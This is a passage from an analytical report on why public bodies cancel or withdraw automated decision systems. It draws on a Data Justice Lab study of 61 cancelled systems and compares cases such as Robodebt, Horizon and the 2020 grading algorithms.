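Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab studied why governments give up automated systems. Between February and September 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners for examples, and searched news reports and official documents. They found 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. They examined 12 of these in depth and interviewed 23 people. A system could have several reasons for cancellation, so the counts for each reason add up to more than 61.

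| Reason that contributed to cancellation | Systems |
|---|---|
| The government's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
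| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

Half of the sample never went beyond a trial. Eighteen entries were bans or moratoriums adopted in advance, many of them on facial recognition, and another 12 systems ended during development or testing. Governments in the sample seem to have cancelled systems most often because they noticed for themselves that the systems didn't work. But a department that drops a pilot has no results already in force to defend, so these early cancellations do little to explain why the Post Office or Ofqual kept defending their systems.

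The other 31 systems were already in use and are a closer match. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of those cancellations, just over half, compared with about two in five across the whole sample. A government review or legal challenge led to 18 of them. Outside pressure seems to matter more once a system is making decisions about people, which is consistent with the Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS cases.

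The researchers acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that it is often hard to tell whether press coverage caused a decision. Few governments published registers of the systems they used, so the team was more likely to find systems that journalists had already written about. This probably raised the share of cases with media coverage.

The larger problem is that the study includes only systems that ended. If journalists had also criticised 39% of the systems still running, the same share as in the sample, coverage would have made no difference to whether a system survived, even though it appeared in 24 cancellations. A researcher who collected cancelled systems in 2018 would have left out Robodebt, which had been in the news for more than a year. The study of 40 campaigns by Johnson and colleagues is stronger on this point because it included 16 in which the organisation kept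 its system, but it left out systems that nobody had campaigned against.

### The cases side by side

The table brings together the five new cases and the original three. "Evidence missing" marks a condition that the available evidence does not settle.

| Output | People affected | Harm easy to see | Deadline for a useful correction | Replacement ready | Politician exposed | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
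| English A-level grades | At least 93,000 with a lowered grade | Yes, at once | Yes | Yes, schools' estimates | Yes, with little to gain | 4 days |
| IB grades | 174,355 received results, number wrong unknown | Yes, but across 152 countries | Yes | Yes, marked coursework | No | 43 days, then revised in part |
| Irish grades | 6,100 through coding errors | Yes | Yes | Yes, teachers' estimates | Yes | Never withdrawn |
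| HMRC suspensions | About 14,000 wrongly suspended | Yes, from October 2025 | No | Yes, tax records for many claimants | Evidence missing | About 3 months, then changed |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Thousands | Some press coverage | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | About 2 years |
| Robodebt debts | Some 433,000 | Yes, from January 2017 | No | No, department had stopped routinely collecting pay records | Yes, with something to gain | A little over 3 years |
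| Horizon shortfalls | About 10,000 eligible for compensation | Little before 2009 | No | No | Little before 2024 | About 20 years |
| Houston teacher scores | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing |

In every case where the issuer withdrew or changed an output within three months, a replacement was ready. Ireland also had a replacement but kept its calculated grades, so having one appears to make a quick retreat possible without causing it. The IB case suggests that a retreat within weeks doesn't require an exposed politician, though one may help explain why England took only days.

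These inferences rest on few cases, and some entries are judgements made by someone who already knew the outcome. For example, the Australian department could legally demand pay records from employers, so one could argue that Robodebt did have a replacement. It would then be a case like Ireland's, where the institution had a replacement available and did not use it. The grading cases are also not separate tests, because they influenced one another. The English dispute followed Scotland's, and the Irish government had watched both.

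The comparison also depends on the starting date. If the count begins at the first wide publicity instead of the first output, HMRC stopped opening cases in about two weeks, faster than the IB, while Robodebt still lasted nearly three years and Horizon about ten. The HMRC scheme ran for three months mainly because few people noticed it in the first half of that time. Once they did, HMRC could correct it cheaply, which the Australian government could not do with Robodebt.
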